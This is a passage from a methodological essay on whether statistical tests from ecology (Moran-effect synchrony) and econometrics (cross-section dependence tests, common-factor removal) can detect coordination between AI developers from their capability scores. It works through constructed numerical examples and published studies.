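| Correlation of a population with the other a year earlier | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Without movement, a gap between the populations fades as slowly as a boom they share. Movement makes the gap fade faster, so the analyst can estimate how persistent the gap and the shared boom are and check whether the gap is less persistent.

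The effects of weather and movement do not simply add up. In the example, weather alone would give a correlation of 0.30 and movement alone 0.24, but together they give 0.51, less than their sum of 0.54. Liebhold and colleagues cite a modelling study that also found the combined synchrony was less than the sum of the two effects. Subtracting the weather's correlation from the observed one therefore gives only a rough estimate of the effect of movement.

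The test also needs a lot of data. In a long series of *n* years, the gap between the two estimated persistences has a standard error of about √(0.95/*n*), where 0.95 is (1 − 0.8²) + (1 − 0.64²). A gap of 0.16 would reach two standard errors only with about 150 years of data. With ten quarterly scores from each of two AI developers, the standard error would be about 0.31, nearly twice the gap.

Even 150 years might not be enough, because the test assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, but droughts can last for years. Persistent shared weather can produce the same one-year correlations as movement. For example, suppose two populations have no movement between them, each has a persistence of 0.64, and 54% of their shared weather carries over to the next year. If the weather is strong enough to give the populations a correlation of 0.51, their sum has a correlation of 0.80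 with its value a year earlier, and their difference has 0.64, the same as with movement. The two cases first differ at two years, when the sum's correlation with its earlier value is 0.60 instead of the 0.64 found with movement. An analyst who wants to use the persistence of the difference as evidence of coupling must first show that the common driver comes and goes quickly.

### Correlation plotted against distance

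When ecologists have data on many populations, they can calculate the correlation for every pair and plot it against the distance between the two. Liebhold and colleagues show a fitted curve for Japanese wood mice that starts at 0.85 and levels off at 0.25. A curve that levels off above zero suggests that something affects even the most distant populations together.

Either movement or shared weather could produce a falling curve, because most animals travel only short distances and the correlation of the weather also falls with distance. In the constructed table below, all populations have a persistence of 0.8, and the calculation treats each pair as if no other populations existed. Movement is 0.1 between neighbours, 0.03 at medium distance and zero between distant populations.

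| Distance (constructed example) | Correlation of the weather | Correlation of populations, no movement | Correlation of populations, with movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 200 km | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 500 km | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both population columns fall with distance, so the decline alone is not evidence of movement. The evidence comes from comparing them with the weather column. Movement raises the correlation by 0.14 between neighbours and by 0.07 at medium distance. *A Simultaneous Test of Synchrony Causal Factors*, an analysis of muskrat and mink furs across Canada, makes the general point that one has to correct for any environmental variable that declines in a similar way before attributing a decline to movement.

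The correction depends on choosing the right weather variable. Liebhold and colleagues note that ecologists seldom know enough about a species to say which aspect of the weather matters most to it. If summer rain drives the populations but the analyst has measured winter temperature, nearby populations may seem too closely correlated for the weather to explain, even though no animal has moved between them.

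A flat curve does not rule out movement either. *Phase locking, the Moran effect and distance decay of synchrony* (2011) explains that when populations go through regular cycles, exchange between neighbours can bring a whole chain of them into step. The correlation may then be high at every distance. Waves cause a different problem, because an ordinary correlation can handle delays badly. Measles epidemics began in big cities and spread outwards at about 5 km a week, so distant towns had similar epidemics at different times. Liebhold and colleagues show two hypothetical series that peak and fall almost together, one slightly behind the other, but have a correlation of only 0.16.

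Comparing species with different mobility avoids some of these difficulties, since species in the same area experience much the same weather. The findings in the review are mixed. British breeding birds that travel further are more synchronised, as the movement explanation predicts, but among six forest insects, from immobile to highly mobile, mobility made little difference. Mobile butterflies were generally more synchronised than others within 5 km. Over longer distances, synchrony was similar regardless of the butterflies' mobility, and correlations declined with distance up to about 200 km. The butterfly results are the most informative because they suggest that movement and weather act over different ranges, which a single correlation or a general decline with distance would not reveal.

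### Sheep that cannot move and bottles that can be mixed

The cleanest way to rule out movement is to study populations that cannot mix. St Kilda, an archipelago off the west coast of Scotland, has Soay sheep on the island of Hirta and black-faced sheep on nearby Boreray. Sheep don't swim, according to one of the researchers quoted in Down To Earth's *Counting sheep* (2015). *Noise and determinism in synchronized sheep dynamics* (Grenfell and colleagues, 1998) used four decades of counts to study the effect of shared weather alone. *Population dynamics in Soay sheep* (Clutton-Brock, Grenfell and colleagues, 2003) reports a correlation of 0.685 between the two islands' logged sheep numbers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.447 to 0.838.

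Moran's theorem would put the correlation between the islands' environments at 0.685 too, but it assumes linear dynamics, which the sheep do not have. The Hirta population tends to grow when it is below a threshold of roughly 1,100 to 1,200 animals and to fall, sometimes in a crash, when it is above it. If one island's population is just above its threshold and the other's is just below, one can grow and the other shrink after the same winter. Grenfell and colleagues therefore calculated that the weather shocks needed a correlation above 0.9 on average to keep the two populations synchronized.

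Blasius and Stone (2000), in *Nonlinearity and the Moran effect*, found a mistake in that calculation. The simulation gave the islands unrelated weather whenever they were on opposite sides of the threshold, so the simulated shocks were less correlated than stated. In a published reply, Grenfell and colleagues accepted this and lowered the required correlation to about 0.8.

Blasius and Stone's second objection was that there were only 18 pairs of counts, and it matters more than the first for anyone with short series. In series that short, a shock correlation of 0.3 produced a population correlation of 0.685 or more in about one simulation in twenty. The data were therefore compatible with anything from fairly weak to very strong similarity in the weather. Eighteen quarterly scores from each of two AI developers would span four and a half years and leave similar doubt about how strongly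 their external drivers were correlated.

Clutton-Brock and colleagues report that the weather variables in the final model, March gales and April temperature, could account for only about 30% of the correlation between the islands. No sheep moved between the islands, so movement cannot explain the other 70%. Sampling luck, the threshold or unmeasured weather might. Correlation that a measured driver fails to explain therefore does not have to come from coupling.

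In a laboratory, researchers can turn movement on and off. Vasseur and Fox did this in *Phase-locking and environmental fluctuations generate synchrony in a predator–prey community* (2009), using two single-celled organisms, the prey *Tetrahymena pyriformis* and its predator *Euplotes patella*. They tested every combination of movement between populations, a shared environment and the predator, with each either present or absent. They had described this design a year earlier in *First experimental demonstration of spatially-synchronous predator-prey dynamics via phase locking* (Fox and Vasseur, 2008). A shared environment synchronised the prey. Movement did so only when the predator was present, because the predator made the prey populations cycle and movement between them synchronised those cycles, a process called phase locking.

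The experiment supports both causes that ecologists had proposed, but the effect of movement depended on what was happening inside each population. An observer who saw no synchrony in the bottles without predators could have wrongly concluded that the populations were isolated.

*Nonlinear Effect of Dispersal Rate on Spatial Synchrony of Predator-Prey Cycles* (Fox, Legault and colleagues, 2013) later measured how much movement is necessary to synchronise populations. The researchers set up 55 pairs of bottles with the same two species, started each pair out of step and gave the two bottles unrelated temperature changes. On weekdays, they exchanged between 0 and 12.5% of the liquid between the bottles. They could analyse only 41 pairs, mainly because populations in the others had died out. Without exchange, the average correlation between paired populations was near zero. With more exchange,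 the fitted average rose quickly at first and then levelled off at about 0.5. An exchange of 2.5% was enough to produce correlations above 0.7 in some pairs.

But pairs with the same rate of exchange often had very different correlations. Some synchronized quickly, some never did, and some synchronized and then fell out of sync. Fox and colleagues could average over several pairs at each rate, but we can observe only one history of AI developers. Its correlation may be far from the average that the same coupling would produce over many repetitions.

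### From animals to AI developers

To apply the test to AI, let *x* and *y* be how far each of two developers' scores is from its own trend each quarter. Chip deliveries, electricity supply and newly published methods correspond to the weather. Movement corresponds to anything that carries progress from one developer to another, such as engineers changing employers or companies copying techniques from rivals' products. This exchange tends to close gaps between developers, as movement does between populations.

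For animals, distance roughly measures both how hard it is to travel between populations and how much their weather differs. It can be misleading even there. Some woodland birds, for example, were more synchronised across forest than across open land, according to the review by Liebhold and colleagues. No single measure replaces distance for AI developers, so the analyst needs separate measures of contact between companies and of exposure to shared external conditions. These may be closely related, because two companies in the same city may hire each other's engineers and also depend on the same electricity grid.

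Suppose that chip deliveries to two developers have a correlation of 0.3, while the developers' detrended scores have a correlation of 0.51 and a persistence of 0.8. If chips were the only source of shocks, Moran's theorem would predict a correlation of 0.3 between the scores, and an exchange of 0.1 per quarter between the developers would explain the excess. If instead chips accounted for half of the shock variance, and unrelated causes such as new training methods accounted for the rest, the scores could have a correlation of 0.51 without any exchange. Those other causes would need a correlation of 0.72 between the developers. This second explanation is hard to dismiss because known weather also left most of the correlation between the St Kilda sheep populations unexplained.

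Common drivers can also offset or reinforce each other. *Insights Into Spatial Synchrony Enabled by Long‐Term Data* reviews cases in which two environmental influences produced either more or less synchrony than they would have if they had acted independently. In another constructed example, two drivers each have a variance of 1 and affect both developers equally, and each developer has its own noise with a variance of 2. If the drivers are independent, the correlation between the developers is 2/4 = 0.5. If the drivers have a correlation of −0.5, perhaps because chip shortages push companies to find more efficient methods, the shared variance is 1 and the correlation between the developers drops to 1/3. Common drivers can therefore be strong even when the correlation between developers is low.

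Moran's theorem also requires both series to have the same dynamics. Laboratory researchers can come close to this by starting isolated reactors from the same microbial community, as in *Integrating Theory and Experiment to Explain the Breakdown of Population Synchrony* (2016). Developers differ in size, release schedules and how long they keep an advantage. *The Geographic Moran Effect* (2026), which carries Moran's idea over to geography, allows each place to respond to a shared influence in its own way. With persistences $a_1$ and $a_2$ and no coupling, the correlation becomes

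$$r = \rho\,\frac{\sqrt{(1-a_1^2)(1-a_2^2)}}{1-a_1a_2}$$

If developer A has a persistence of 0.9 and developer B has 0.3, identical shocks give their scores a correlation of only 0.57. Both respond to each shock at the same moment, but A's response lasts longer, which makes B appear to lead A. B's score has a correlation of 0.51 with A's score in the next quarter, whereas A's score has a correlation of only 0.17 with B's next one. An analyst can avoid mistaking this for leadership by testing whether B's past scores help to predict A's score once A's own past scores are in the equation, which they don't in this example.

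The small number of developers is another obstacle. Five developers form ten pairs, and each developer appears in four of them, so one unusual company affects 40% of the plot. Ecologists account for this overlap by repeatedly drawing a new random sample of the populations, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the curve each time. This works with dozens of populations, but five developers allow only 126 different samples. Each draw would contain between three and four distinct companies on average, so the resulting confidence interval would be unreliable.

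Finally, developers act on plans and expectations. Mixing microbes always reduces the gap between their populations, whereas competition between companies can widen it. A developer in the lead may attract customers and money, buy more chips and pull further ahead. The equations can represent this with a negative *m*. With *m* at −0.1, and the persistence at 0.8 and the shock correlation at 0.3 as before, the difference between the developers has a persistence of 0.96 and their correlation is −0.42. The influence is as strong as in the original example, but an analyst who searched only for positive correlations would miss it. Developers can also respond to events that have not happened yet, for example by launching a model a week before a rival's expected release, so the response appears in the data before the event that caused it.

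Agreements fit the ecological categories poorly. An agreed pause that slows two developers equally lowers the sum of their indicators but leaves the difference unchanged, so it would look like shared weather in the test. If they instead agree to share research so that neither falls behind, gaps between them will fade faster and the estimate of *m* will rise, as it would if the weaker company copied the stronger one without permission.

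## Removing common factors and testing what remains

The ecologists' comparison needs a distance or a substitute for one, which economists who compare countries or firms often lack. These economists use a panel, a table of several units observed over the same periods, and analyze all the pairs in it together. They check whether the units move together at all, estimate whatever is common to all of them, subtract it, and test whether the residuals are still correlated.

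### Pooling all the pairs

The usual test is the CD (cross-section dependence) test of the econometrician Hashem Pesaran, which Juodis and Reese (2018), in *The Incidental Parameters Problem in Testing for Remaining Cross-section Correlation*, describe as by far the most widely used. Its statistic is

$$CD = \sqrt{\frac{2T}{N(N-1)}}\;\sum_{i<j} r_{ij}$$

Here *N* is the number of developers, *T* is the number of periods and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between developers *i* and *j*. If the developers are independent, each correlation scatters around zero with a variance of about 1/*T*. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so the sum of the correlations has a variance of about *N*(*N* − 1)/(2*T*), which the square root in front rescales to 1. CD then roughly follows a standard normal distribution and falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

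With 5 developers and 10 quarters, the square root is √(20/20) = 1, so CD is the sum of the ten correlations. In a constructed example where these average 0.3, CD is 3.0. Independent developers would produce a value that far from zero about three times in a thousand. Pooling the pairs makes it possible to reject independence with an average correlation of only 0.2, whereas a single pair observed for ten quarters would need a correlation above 0.6.

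The analyst still doesn't know which developers are dependent or why. All ten pairs might have a correlation of 0.3 because of a chip shortage, for a total of 3.0. The total would be the same if four developers had correlations of 0.5 with one another and the fifth were uncorrelated with them. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Cross–Sectional Dependence in Large Panels*, call independence an extreme hypothesis and point out that rejecting it provides little information about how the units are related.

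CD can also miss strong dependence, because positive and negative correlations cancel in the sum. Suppose that two developers rely on one supplier's chips, three rely on another's, and whatever helps one group hurts the other. If the correlation is 0.6 for each of the four pairs within groups and −0.4 for each of the six pairs between groups, the sum is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. These figures are hypothetical, but export controls that divert chips from one country's developers to another's could have a similar effect.

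The scale factor also assumes that a developer's deviations in successive quarters are unrelated. If they have a persistence of 0.8, the value used for detrended scores in the ecological examples, the correlation between two unrelated developers varies about 2.1 times as widely in a long series. A CD of 3.0 is then equivalent to only about 1.4. Quarterly changes are safer than detrended scores for this test because differencing removes most of the persistence.

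### Subtracting what all developers share

Having found dependence, the analyst tries to remove the part that comes from common drivers. The simplest way is to subtract each developer's own average over time and then the average of all developers in each quarter, which is the time effect. In the equation from the first section, without coupling, developer *i*'s change is its trend $a_i$ plus $b_iF_t$ plus noise $e_{i,t}$. Apart from the small corrections for averages over time, subtraction leaves

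$$(b_i-\bar b)\,F_t + (e_{i,t}-\bar e_t)$$

where the bars stand for averages over developers. The driver vanishes only if all exposures are equal.

In a constructed example, five developers have exposures to chip supply of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75. A chip shortage with a value of −4 lowers their indicators by 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 points, or 2 on average. After the analyst subtracts the average, the least exposed developer seems to have gained a point and the most exposed to have lost one. The signs reverse when chips become plentiful. These two developers' residuals will therefore move in opposite directions as long as chip supply fluctuates, and someone who didn't know about the exposures might suspect that one was taking business from the other.

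Econometricians deal with unequal exposures by estimating a common factor. In *Interactive, Grouped and Non-separable Fixed Effects*, Ditzen and Karavias (2025) distinguish time effects, which add the same $f_t$ to every unit, from interactive effects, which multiply $f_t$ by an exposure $z_i$ that differs between units. One way to estimate interactive effects is to regress each developer's changes on the average change of all developers. In the example, the average falls by 2 points and the least exposed developer has a slope of 0.5, so the regression predicts its loss of 1 point exactly. Another way is to choose the factor and exposures that minimize the sum of squared residuals. An analyst can do this by estimating the factor in each quarter with the exposures held fixed, then estimating the exposures with the factor held fixed, and repeating both steps until neither estimate changes.

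Ditzen and Karavias recommend such models to applied researchers partly because including an unnecessary factor only reduces precision, while omitting a necessary one can bias the estimates. That advice suits a hundred countries with fifty years of data better than five developers with ten quarters. The smaller dataset has 50 numbers, of which 45 are free to vary after the analyst removes each developer's average. A time effect uses up 9 of these. Sorting developers into two groups, such as American and Chinese, and giving each group its own time effect uses 18. One common factor with separate exposures uses 13, and two use 24, which is more than half of the available information, and there could easily be more than two common drivers.

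### Strong and weak dependence

How widely the dependence extends determines whether a common factor can account for it. Basak and Das (2018), in *Understanding Cross-sectional Dependence in Panel Data*, measure this extent by the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, the table of the units' variances and covariances. This eigenvalue is the greatest variance a weighted sum of the units can have when the squared weights add up to 1. If each of *N* units has a variance of 1, the eigenvalue is 1 when the units are independent and 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ when every pair has the same positive correlation ρ.

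Dependence is **weak** if this eigenvalue stays below a fixed limit no matter how many units the analyst adds, **strong** if it grows in proportion to the number of units, and **moderate** if it falls between the two. The constructed example in the table below has correlations of 0.5 within each cluster and zero elsewhere.

| Number of units | Largest eigenvalue, clusters of 2 (weak) | Clusters of √*N* units (moderate) | All units in one cluster (strong) |
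|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 200.5 |

In the last column, all correlations are equal, so *N* divided by the largest eigenvalue gives the number of independent developers the group is equivalent to, as in the first section.

Basak and Das prove that dependence is strong if and only if the data contain a common factor, meaning a series to which a substantial share of the units are exposed. A common factor adds to the covariance matrix a part whose largest eigenvalue grows with *N*, and unrelated noise cannot cancel it. For the converse, they show that the part of the matrix belonging to the eigenvalues that grow with *N* has exactly the form that common factors would produce. The proof makes no assumption about where the factor comes from.

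These definitions describe what happens as the number of units increases without limit, but there are too few leading AI developers to test whether the eigenvalue keeps growing. With five developers, the distinction is partly a matter of judgement. The largest eigenvalue is 2 if three developers have correlations of 0.5 with one another and the other two are independent, but it is also 2 if all five have correlations of 0.25 with one another. An econometrician studying 400 companies would call a link between three of them weak, but three AI developers may make up most of the industry.

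Gao and colleagues estimate how many units a common factor affects. In their model, a factor substantially affects about $N^{\alpha}$ of the *N* units, where α lies between 0 and 1. Among 500 companies, a factor with an α of 0.5 affects about 22 of them, and one with an α of 0.9 affects about 270. They estimate α from the covariance between the units' average in one period and their average some periods later, assuming that common factors persist for longer than the units' own noise. They applied the method to economic data from many countries and to the shares in the S&P 500. A forecaster would want to know how many AI developers move together, but the method isn't usable for five developers, because there are few possible answers and the average still contains a fifth of each developer's noise.

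### An agreement that includes everyone

The equivalence between strong dependence and common factors has an awkward consequence for anyone looking for coordination. Suppose an agreement imposes a restraint $R_t$ in quarter *t* and slows developer *i* by $d_i$ points for each unit of restraint. The developer's change is then

$$x_{i,t} = a_i + b_i F_t - d_i R_t + e_{i,t}$$

The driver and the agreement take the same form, a common series multiplied by a number for each developer. If the agreement slows all five developers by 2 points a quarter for a year, the quarterly averages absorb the whole 8 points. The residuals are then the same as they would have been without an agreement, so any test based on them gives the same result.

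Subtracting the average leaves unequal compliance visible in the residuals. If an agreement lowers four developers' indicators by 2 points but a fifth developer secretly ignores it, the average falls by 1.6 points, so the fifth developer's residual rises by 1.6 and the others' fall by 0.4. But a developer with a large stock of chips would produce the same pattern during a chip shortage. Subtracting an estimated common factor instead removes the difference in both cases, because the estimate gives that developer a lower exposure to the factor.

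A leader whom everyone follows is just as hard to detect. In another constructed example, the leader falls 4 points below its trend, and four followers respond in the same quarter by slowing down by 2 points each. The average falls by 2.4 points. Subtracting it leaves the leader 1.6 points down and each follower 0.4 points up, so the followers seem to have gained from the leader's slowdown. An estimated factor fits this episode exactly if the leader's exposure is twice each follower's. But a large exposure isn't evidence of leadership, because a developer that depended heavily on scarce chips would have one too. It would be a slightly better hint if the leader's series matched the factor almost exactly, with no noise of its own.

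The method can only detect dependence within a subset of the developers, such as two that have agreed on something without the other three. It can't show whether the whole industry agreed to a slowdown, which is usually what most people want to know. Even dependence within a subset is hard to detect when there are few developers, because subtracting the common factor itself affects the residuals.

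### Residuals that have to cancel

After an analyst has subtracted the average of five developers, their five residuals add up to zero in every quarter. If one is positive, the others have to be negative on balance. The sum never varies, so its variance is zero. If each residual has variance *v* and each pair has covariance *c*, this means

$$Nv + N(N-1)c = 0, \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

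With five developers, the residual correlations average −0.25 even if the developers act independently. Substituting this average into the CD formula gives −√(*NT*/(2(*N* − 1))), which is −2.5 for 5 developers and 10 quarters. An analyst who compared −2.5 with ±1.96 would reject independence and might conclude that developers gain at each other's expense.

| Number of developers (independent, equal noise) | Average residual correlation | CD with 10 quarters | CD with 40 quarters |
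|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.00 | −3.2 | −6.3 |
| 5 | −0.25 | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| 10 | −0.11 | −2.4 | −4.7 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −2.2 | −4.5 |

Adding developers makes each correlation negligible but hardly changes CD, because the number of pairs grows at the same time. Adding quarters makes matters worse. Juodis and Reese, who worked out this problem, show that CD drifts towards −√(*T*/2) as the number of units grows. In their simulations with 25 units and almost equal noise, its average was −3.5 for 25 periods and −10.2 for 200, although there was no dependence left to find. (Their formula gives −2.0 rather than −2.5 for five developers and ten quarters. It treats the variance of the noise as known, whereas in practice one calculates correlations from the residuals, whose variance the subtraction has reduced by a fifth.)

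Simply adding 2.5 to the result would not repair the test. When all developers are equally noisy, CD after subtraction is almost a constant, and what little variation remains has nothing to do with correlations between developers. A constructed example shows how insensitive it becomes. Developers A and B have a private arrangement that gives their noise a correlation of 0.6, and the other three are independent. If the analyst knew the common driver exactly and removed it, the ten correlations would be 0.6 and nine zeros. After subtracting the average of the five developers instead, the long-run values are:

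- 0.34 between A and B
- −0.38 between either of them and any of the other three
- −0.18 among the other three

These add up to a CD of −2.47, compared with −2.50 without the arrangement. A and B stand out in the table of correlations because theirs is the only positive one. But with only ten quarters of data, chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.34 somewhere among the ten pairs. By a rough calculation, the largest residual correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be convincing, and A and B would reach that about one time in six. Testing single pairs requires more data than monthly or quarterly scores provide.

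A CD close to zero can also be misleading. Suppose, as an extreme example, that a driver affects four developers equally and the fifth not at all, and that the driver's standard deviation is six times that of each developer's noise. After subtraction, the four exposed developers have correlations of 0.55 with one another and −0.82 with the fifth, yet CD is about 0.06. An analyst who used CD to choose between models, as Juodis and Reese report that some economists do, would have judged this model nearly perfect.

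Their own correction multiplies each unit's residuals by +1 or −1 at random before adding up the products for all pairs. It then divides by the average squared residual:

$$CD_W = \left(\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t}\hat e_{i,t}^{\,2}\right)^{-1}\sqrt{\frac{2}{TN(N-1)}}\;\sum_t\sum_{i<j} (w_i\hat e_{i,t})(w_j\hat e_{j,t})$$

Here $\hat e_{i,t}$ is the residual and $w_i$ is the random sign. On average, half of the pairs have opposite signs, so the forced negative correlations count as positive about half of the time and the bias averages out. The random signs also flip correlations that come from real dependence, so real dependence makes large values of either sign more common instead of shifting the statistic in one direction. This makes the test less powerful.

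The correction relies on many units, and the smallest panel in the simulation results that Juodis and Reese report for the ordinary test has 25. With five developers, only 16 sign patterns differ in effect. In one of them all the signs agree, and an analyst who drew it would get −2.5 again. Juodis and Reese suggest combining about 30 draws so that the result depends less on any single draw, but with five developers many of those draws would be repeats.

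To recover some power, they also propose adding the absolute value of every correlation above 2√(ln *N*/*T*), a level that correlations in a large panel seldom exceed by chance. For 5 developers and 10 quarters, this threshold is 0.80, so the arrangement between A and B, which has a residual correlation of 0.34, would normally add nothing.

A later correction, CD*, adjusts the original statistic for the bias instead of using random signs. In large panels it approaches a standard normal distribution whether the common factors are strong or weak, and the uncorrected CD remains valid if they are all weak. In simulations with no remaining dependence, CD* rejected about as often as it should, even with non-normal noise. The random-sign test rejected too often with such noise and had little power to detect dependence between neighbours in a network. That pattern is closer to what one would look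 for among AI developers, so CD* seems the better choice in a large panel. But CD* also relies on the panel being large, and no correction to the statistic can recover an industry-wide agreement that the analyst has already removed with the common factors.

Another option is to subtract the mean of only the three developers other than A and B. This replaces one artefact with another, because the adjusted indicators for A and B now both contain the same noise from the other three, with the sign reversed. That noise alone gives them a correlation of +0.25, so a pair that isn't coordinating would look slightly suspicious.

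Subtracting a factor measured outside the panel is usually better, because the bias comes from using the developers' own data to estimate a new number for every period. Subtracting the effect of chip deliveries, for instance, requires estimating only one exposure per developer, and the ordinary CD test still works after that. In the constructed example below, deliveries account for 30% of the variance of each developer's quarterly changes, a second shared cause accounts for 20%, and unrelated noise accounts for the rest.

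| What the analyst subtracts, apart from each developer's average | Average correlation | CD, 5 developers and 10 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| The effect of chip deliveries | 0.29 | 2.9 |
| The average of all five developers | −0.25 | −2.5 |

The second cause could be an agreement or an unmeasured training method. Its effect remains in the middle row, but subtracting the average removes it along with the effect of chip deliveries.

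### The closest work on AI developers

No published study appears to have tested developers' capability scores for coordination, whether with CD or with any other test. Some work on AI does use the same building blocks, however. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated shared progress from the advantages of individual developers. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted

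$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model *i*'s score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and $c_i is the computing power used to train it. The time effect $\delta_t$ is shared by all models released in the same period, with three periods of nine to twelve months each. The developer effect $\nu_j$ represents the "secret sauce", developer *j*'s lasting advantage at a given amount of computing power. The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is specific to the individual model.

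Computing power explained 32% of the variation in the full sample, and 47% was specific to individual models. Across the full sample and three narrower ones, developer effects explained between 14% and 34%, and shared progress only between 3% and 10%. Shared progress explained little because most of the 809 models differ far more in size than in release date, so its small share doesn't mean that progress was slow.

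Comparing two coefficients gives the size of the shared gain. Ten times as much computing power raised the transformed score by 0.789, and release in the last period rather than the first raised it by 0.692. The later date therefore had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation with the published coefficients gives a factor of only 2.2, and the time effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Mertens and colleagues split these models by computing power, the coefficients imply a factor of about 50 in the upper half and less than 2 in the lower half. The figure of 7.5 is therefore probably not a reliable estimate of how much the leading developers have gained together.

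At the frontier, computing power explained most of the performance. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 higher on the transformed scale. Computing power alone would have raised the score by 2.9, shared progress by 0.7 and the change of developer by 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model, which lowered it by 1.3. (The parts don't sum exactly because of rounding.) Computing power accounted for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's. The figures for several large proprietary models, including their training data, are outside estimates, but scaling remained the main source of frontier progress when Mertens and colleagues left those models out.

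The time effect, $\delta_t$, has been interpreted as shared algorithmic progress, and some of it surely is. But $\delta_t$ measures only how much better models from one period did than models from another with the same computing power. Suppose a university group publishes a better training method and every developer adopts it. This is a common driver, and it raises $\delta_t$ by making every developer more efficient. If one developer instead invents the method in secret and its rivals copy it by hiring its engineers, that is coupling, but $\delta_t$ still rises. Each period is long enough for a secret to spread through much of the industry, so $\delta_t$ doesn't reveal the order of adoption. An agreement to exchange research would also raise $\delta_t$, as would a leak of test questions into everyone's training data.

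The computing term may be the bigger problem for detecting coordination. Developers might match each other's spending on chips, or agree to limit it. Either would change $c_i$, and the regression would attribute the resulting scores to scaling. An agreement to train smaller models for a year could therefore be fully effective without showing up in the time effects or the residuals. Controlling for computing power makes sense when the aim is to measure efficiency, as it was here, but it removes what is probably the main way leading developers could slow down together.

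One could still try to test the residuals by averaging them for each developer and period, but three periods are far too few for the CD test. The sample covers ten quarters, and Mertens and colleagues tried quarterly time effects as a check, though they warn that some quarters contain too few models. They also exclude reasoning models because the computing power these models use while answering is unknown.

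Shared progress changed most visibly with reasoning models. Epoch AI found a trend break on three of four measures, with both a one-off jump in performance and a steeper trend. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and compared their predictions for later models, mainly over the following six months. It describes its method for ranking the close contenders as approximate, not a formal statistical test. It also notes that developers began to use more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and written-out reasoning within the same few months, so the break can't be attributed to any one of these.

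The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on these conditions. The result fits the idea that a new method raised scores where developers applied it, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. It is also a reason for caution about time effects, because the same method can produce a large shared jump on one indicator and none on another.

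A method that spreads gradually can create residual correlation that an analyst would mistake for coordination. Suppose reasoning methods give each of five developers a single jump of 6 points, which developer A gets in the first quarter and the other four get in the third. Subtracting each quarter's average across developers leaves A with +4.8 in the first quarter and −4.8 in the third, while the others each have −1.2 and then +1.2. The four late adopters seem to move together, in the opposite direction from A, though they may only have read the same papers. Epoch pooled developers instead of following each one, so its results don't show how staggered adoption was.

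Share prices offer far more observations than capability scores. Campos-Martins (2024), in *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, studied the daily returns of 15 US-listed companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, from March 2004 to March 2024. She removed the movements of the stock market and the average movement of the 15 shares, and scaled each company's residuals by their predicted volatility. The residuals should then be uncorrelated, but their squares will be positively correlated if many companies have unusually large movements on the same day, in whatever direction.

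The average correlation of the squares was only 0.034, but with two decades of daily data the test statistic was 17.8. With 5 developers and 10 quarters, the same correlation would give a CD of 0.34, far too small to notice. After Campos-Martins removed one estimated volatility factor, the average correlation fell to −0.021 and the statistic to −9.6. Her test detects only positive correlation, so she concludes that one factor is enough. Estimating a separate number for each day from the same 15 shares might also produce a clearly negative value, for the reason Juodis and Reese describe.

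In a small group, one company's news can also look like a common shock. The fourth-largest common shock was on 21 July 2004, when shares in the software company Salesforce fell 27% after it warned that its profits would disappoint. Several of the 15 companies had not yet been listed, so Salesforce carried more weight than it would have later.

To separate AI news from general shocks such as elections and pandemics, Campos-Martins estimated the volatility that AI-related shares had in common with funds covering all sectors of the US economy, removed it, and then looked for what the AI-related shares still had in common. This improves on subtracting the industry's own average because the effects of an event confined to AI can remain. The effects of an agreement between AI developers would remain, but so would those of an export ban on AI chips, and the method does not reliably identify what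 caused the largest remaining shocks. Campos-Martins matched these shocks to product launches, acquisitions and policy announcements around the same dates, but acknowledged that relevant news was often hard to find.

The estimated exposures to AI-specific shocks are also odd. They are highest for IBM and Cisco, but 0.034 for Nvidia and zero for Salesforce and Tesla, which Campos-Martins calls surprising. The first step may have removed some of the AI news along with the general news, because large technology companies carry so much weight in the sector funds.

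## Comparing groups with different exposure and contact

Subtracting the movement that all developers share also removes the effect of any agreement that includes all of them. But developers don't all depend on the same suppliers, laws and evaluators, and some are in much closer contact than others. If the indicators of two companies in close contact move together more than those of two companies without contact, and both pairs buy from the same suppliers, then contact is a plausible explanation. Economists have made comparisons like this for decades, often among schoolchildren, and have worked out in detail how they fail.

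### The reflection problem

Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, asked if data on behaviour can show whether a group's average behaviour influences its members. Members may behave alike because they influence one another, because they have similar characteristics, or because they share an environment. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, compares the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knows nothing about optics can't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

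The standard linear model is

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta\,\bar y + \gamma\,x_i + \delta\,\bar x + \varepsilon_i$$

For AI developers, $y_i$ could be the growth of developer *i*'s capability score and $x_i$ the growth of its computing power. The bars stand for averages over the developer's group, such as all developers in one country. The coefficient γ is the effect of the developer's own computing power, β is the effect of the group's results, and δ is the effect of the group's computing power, which might matter because companies with more chips publish more experiments.

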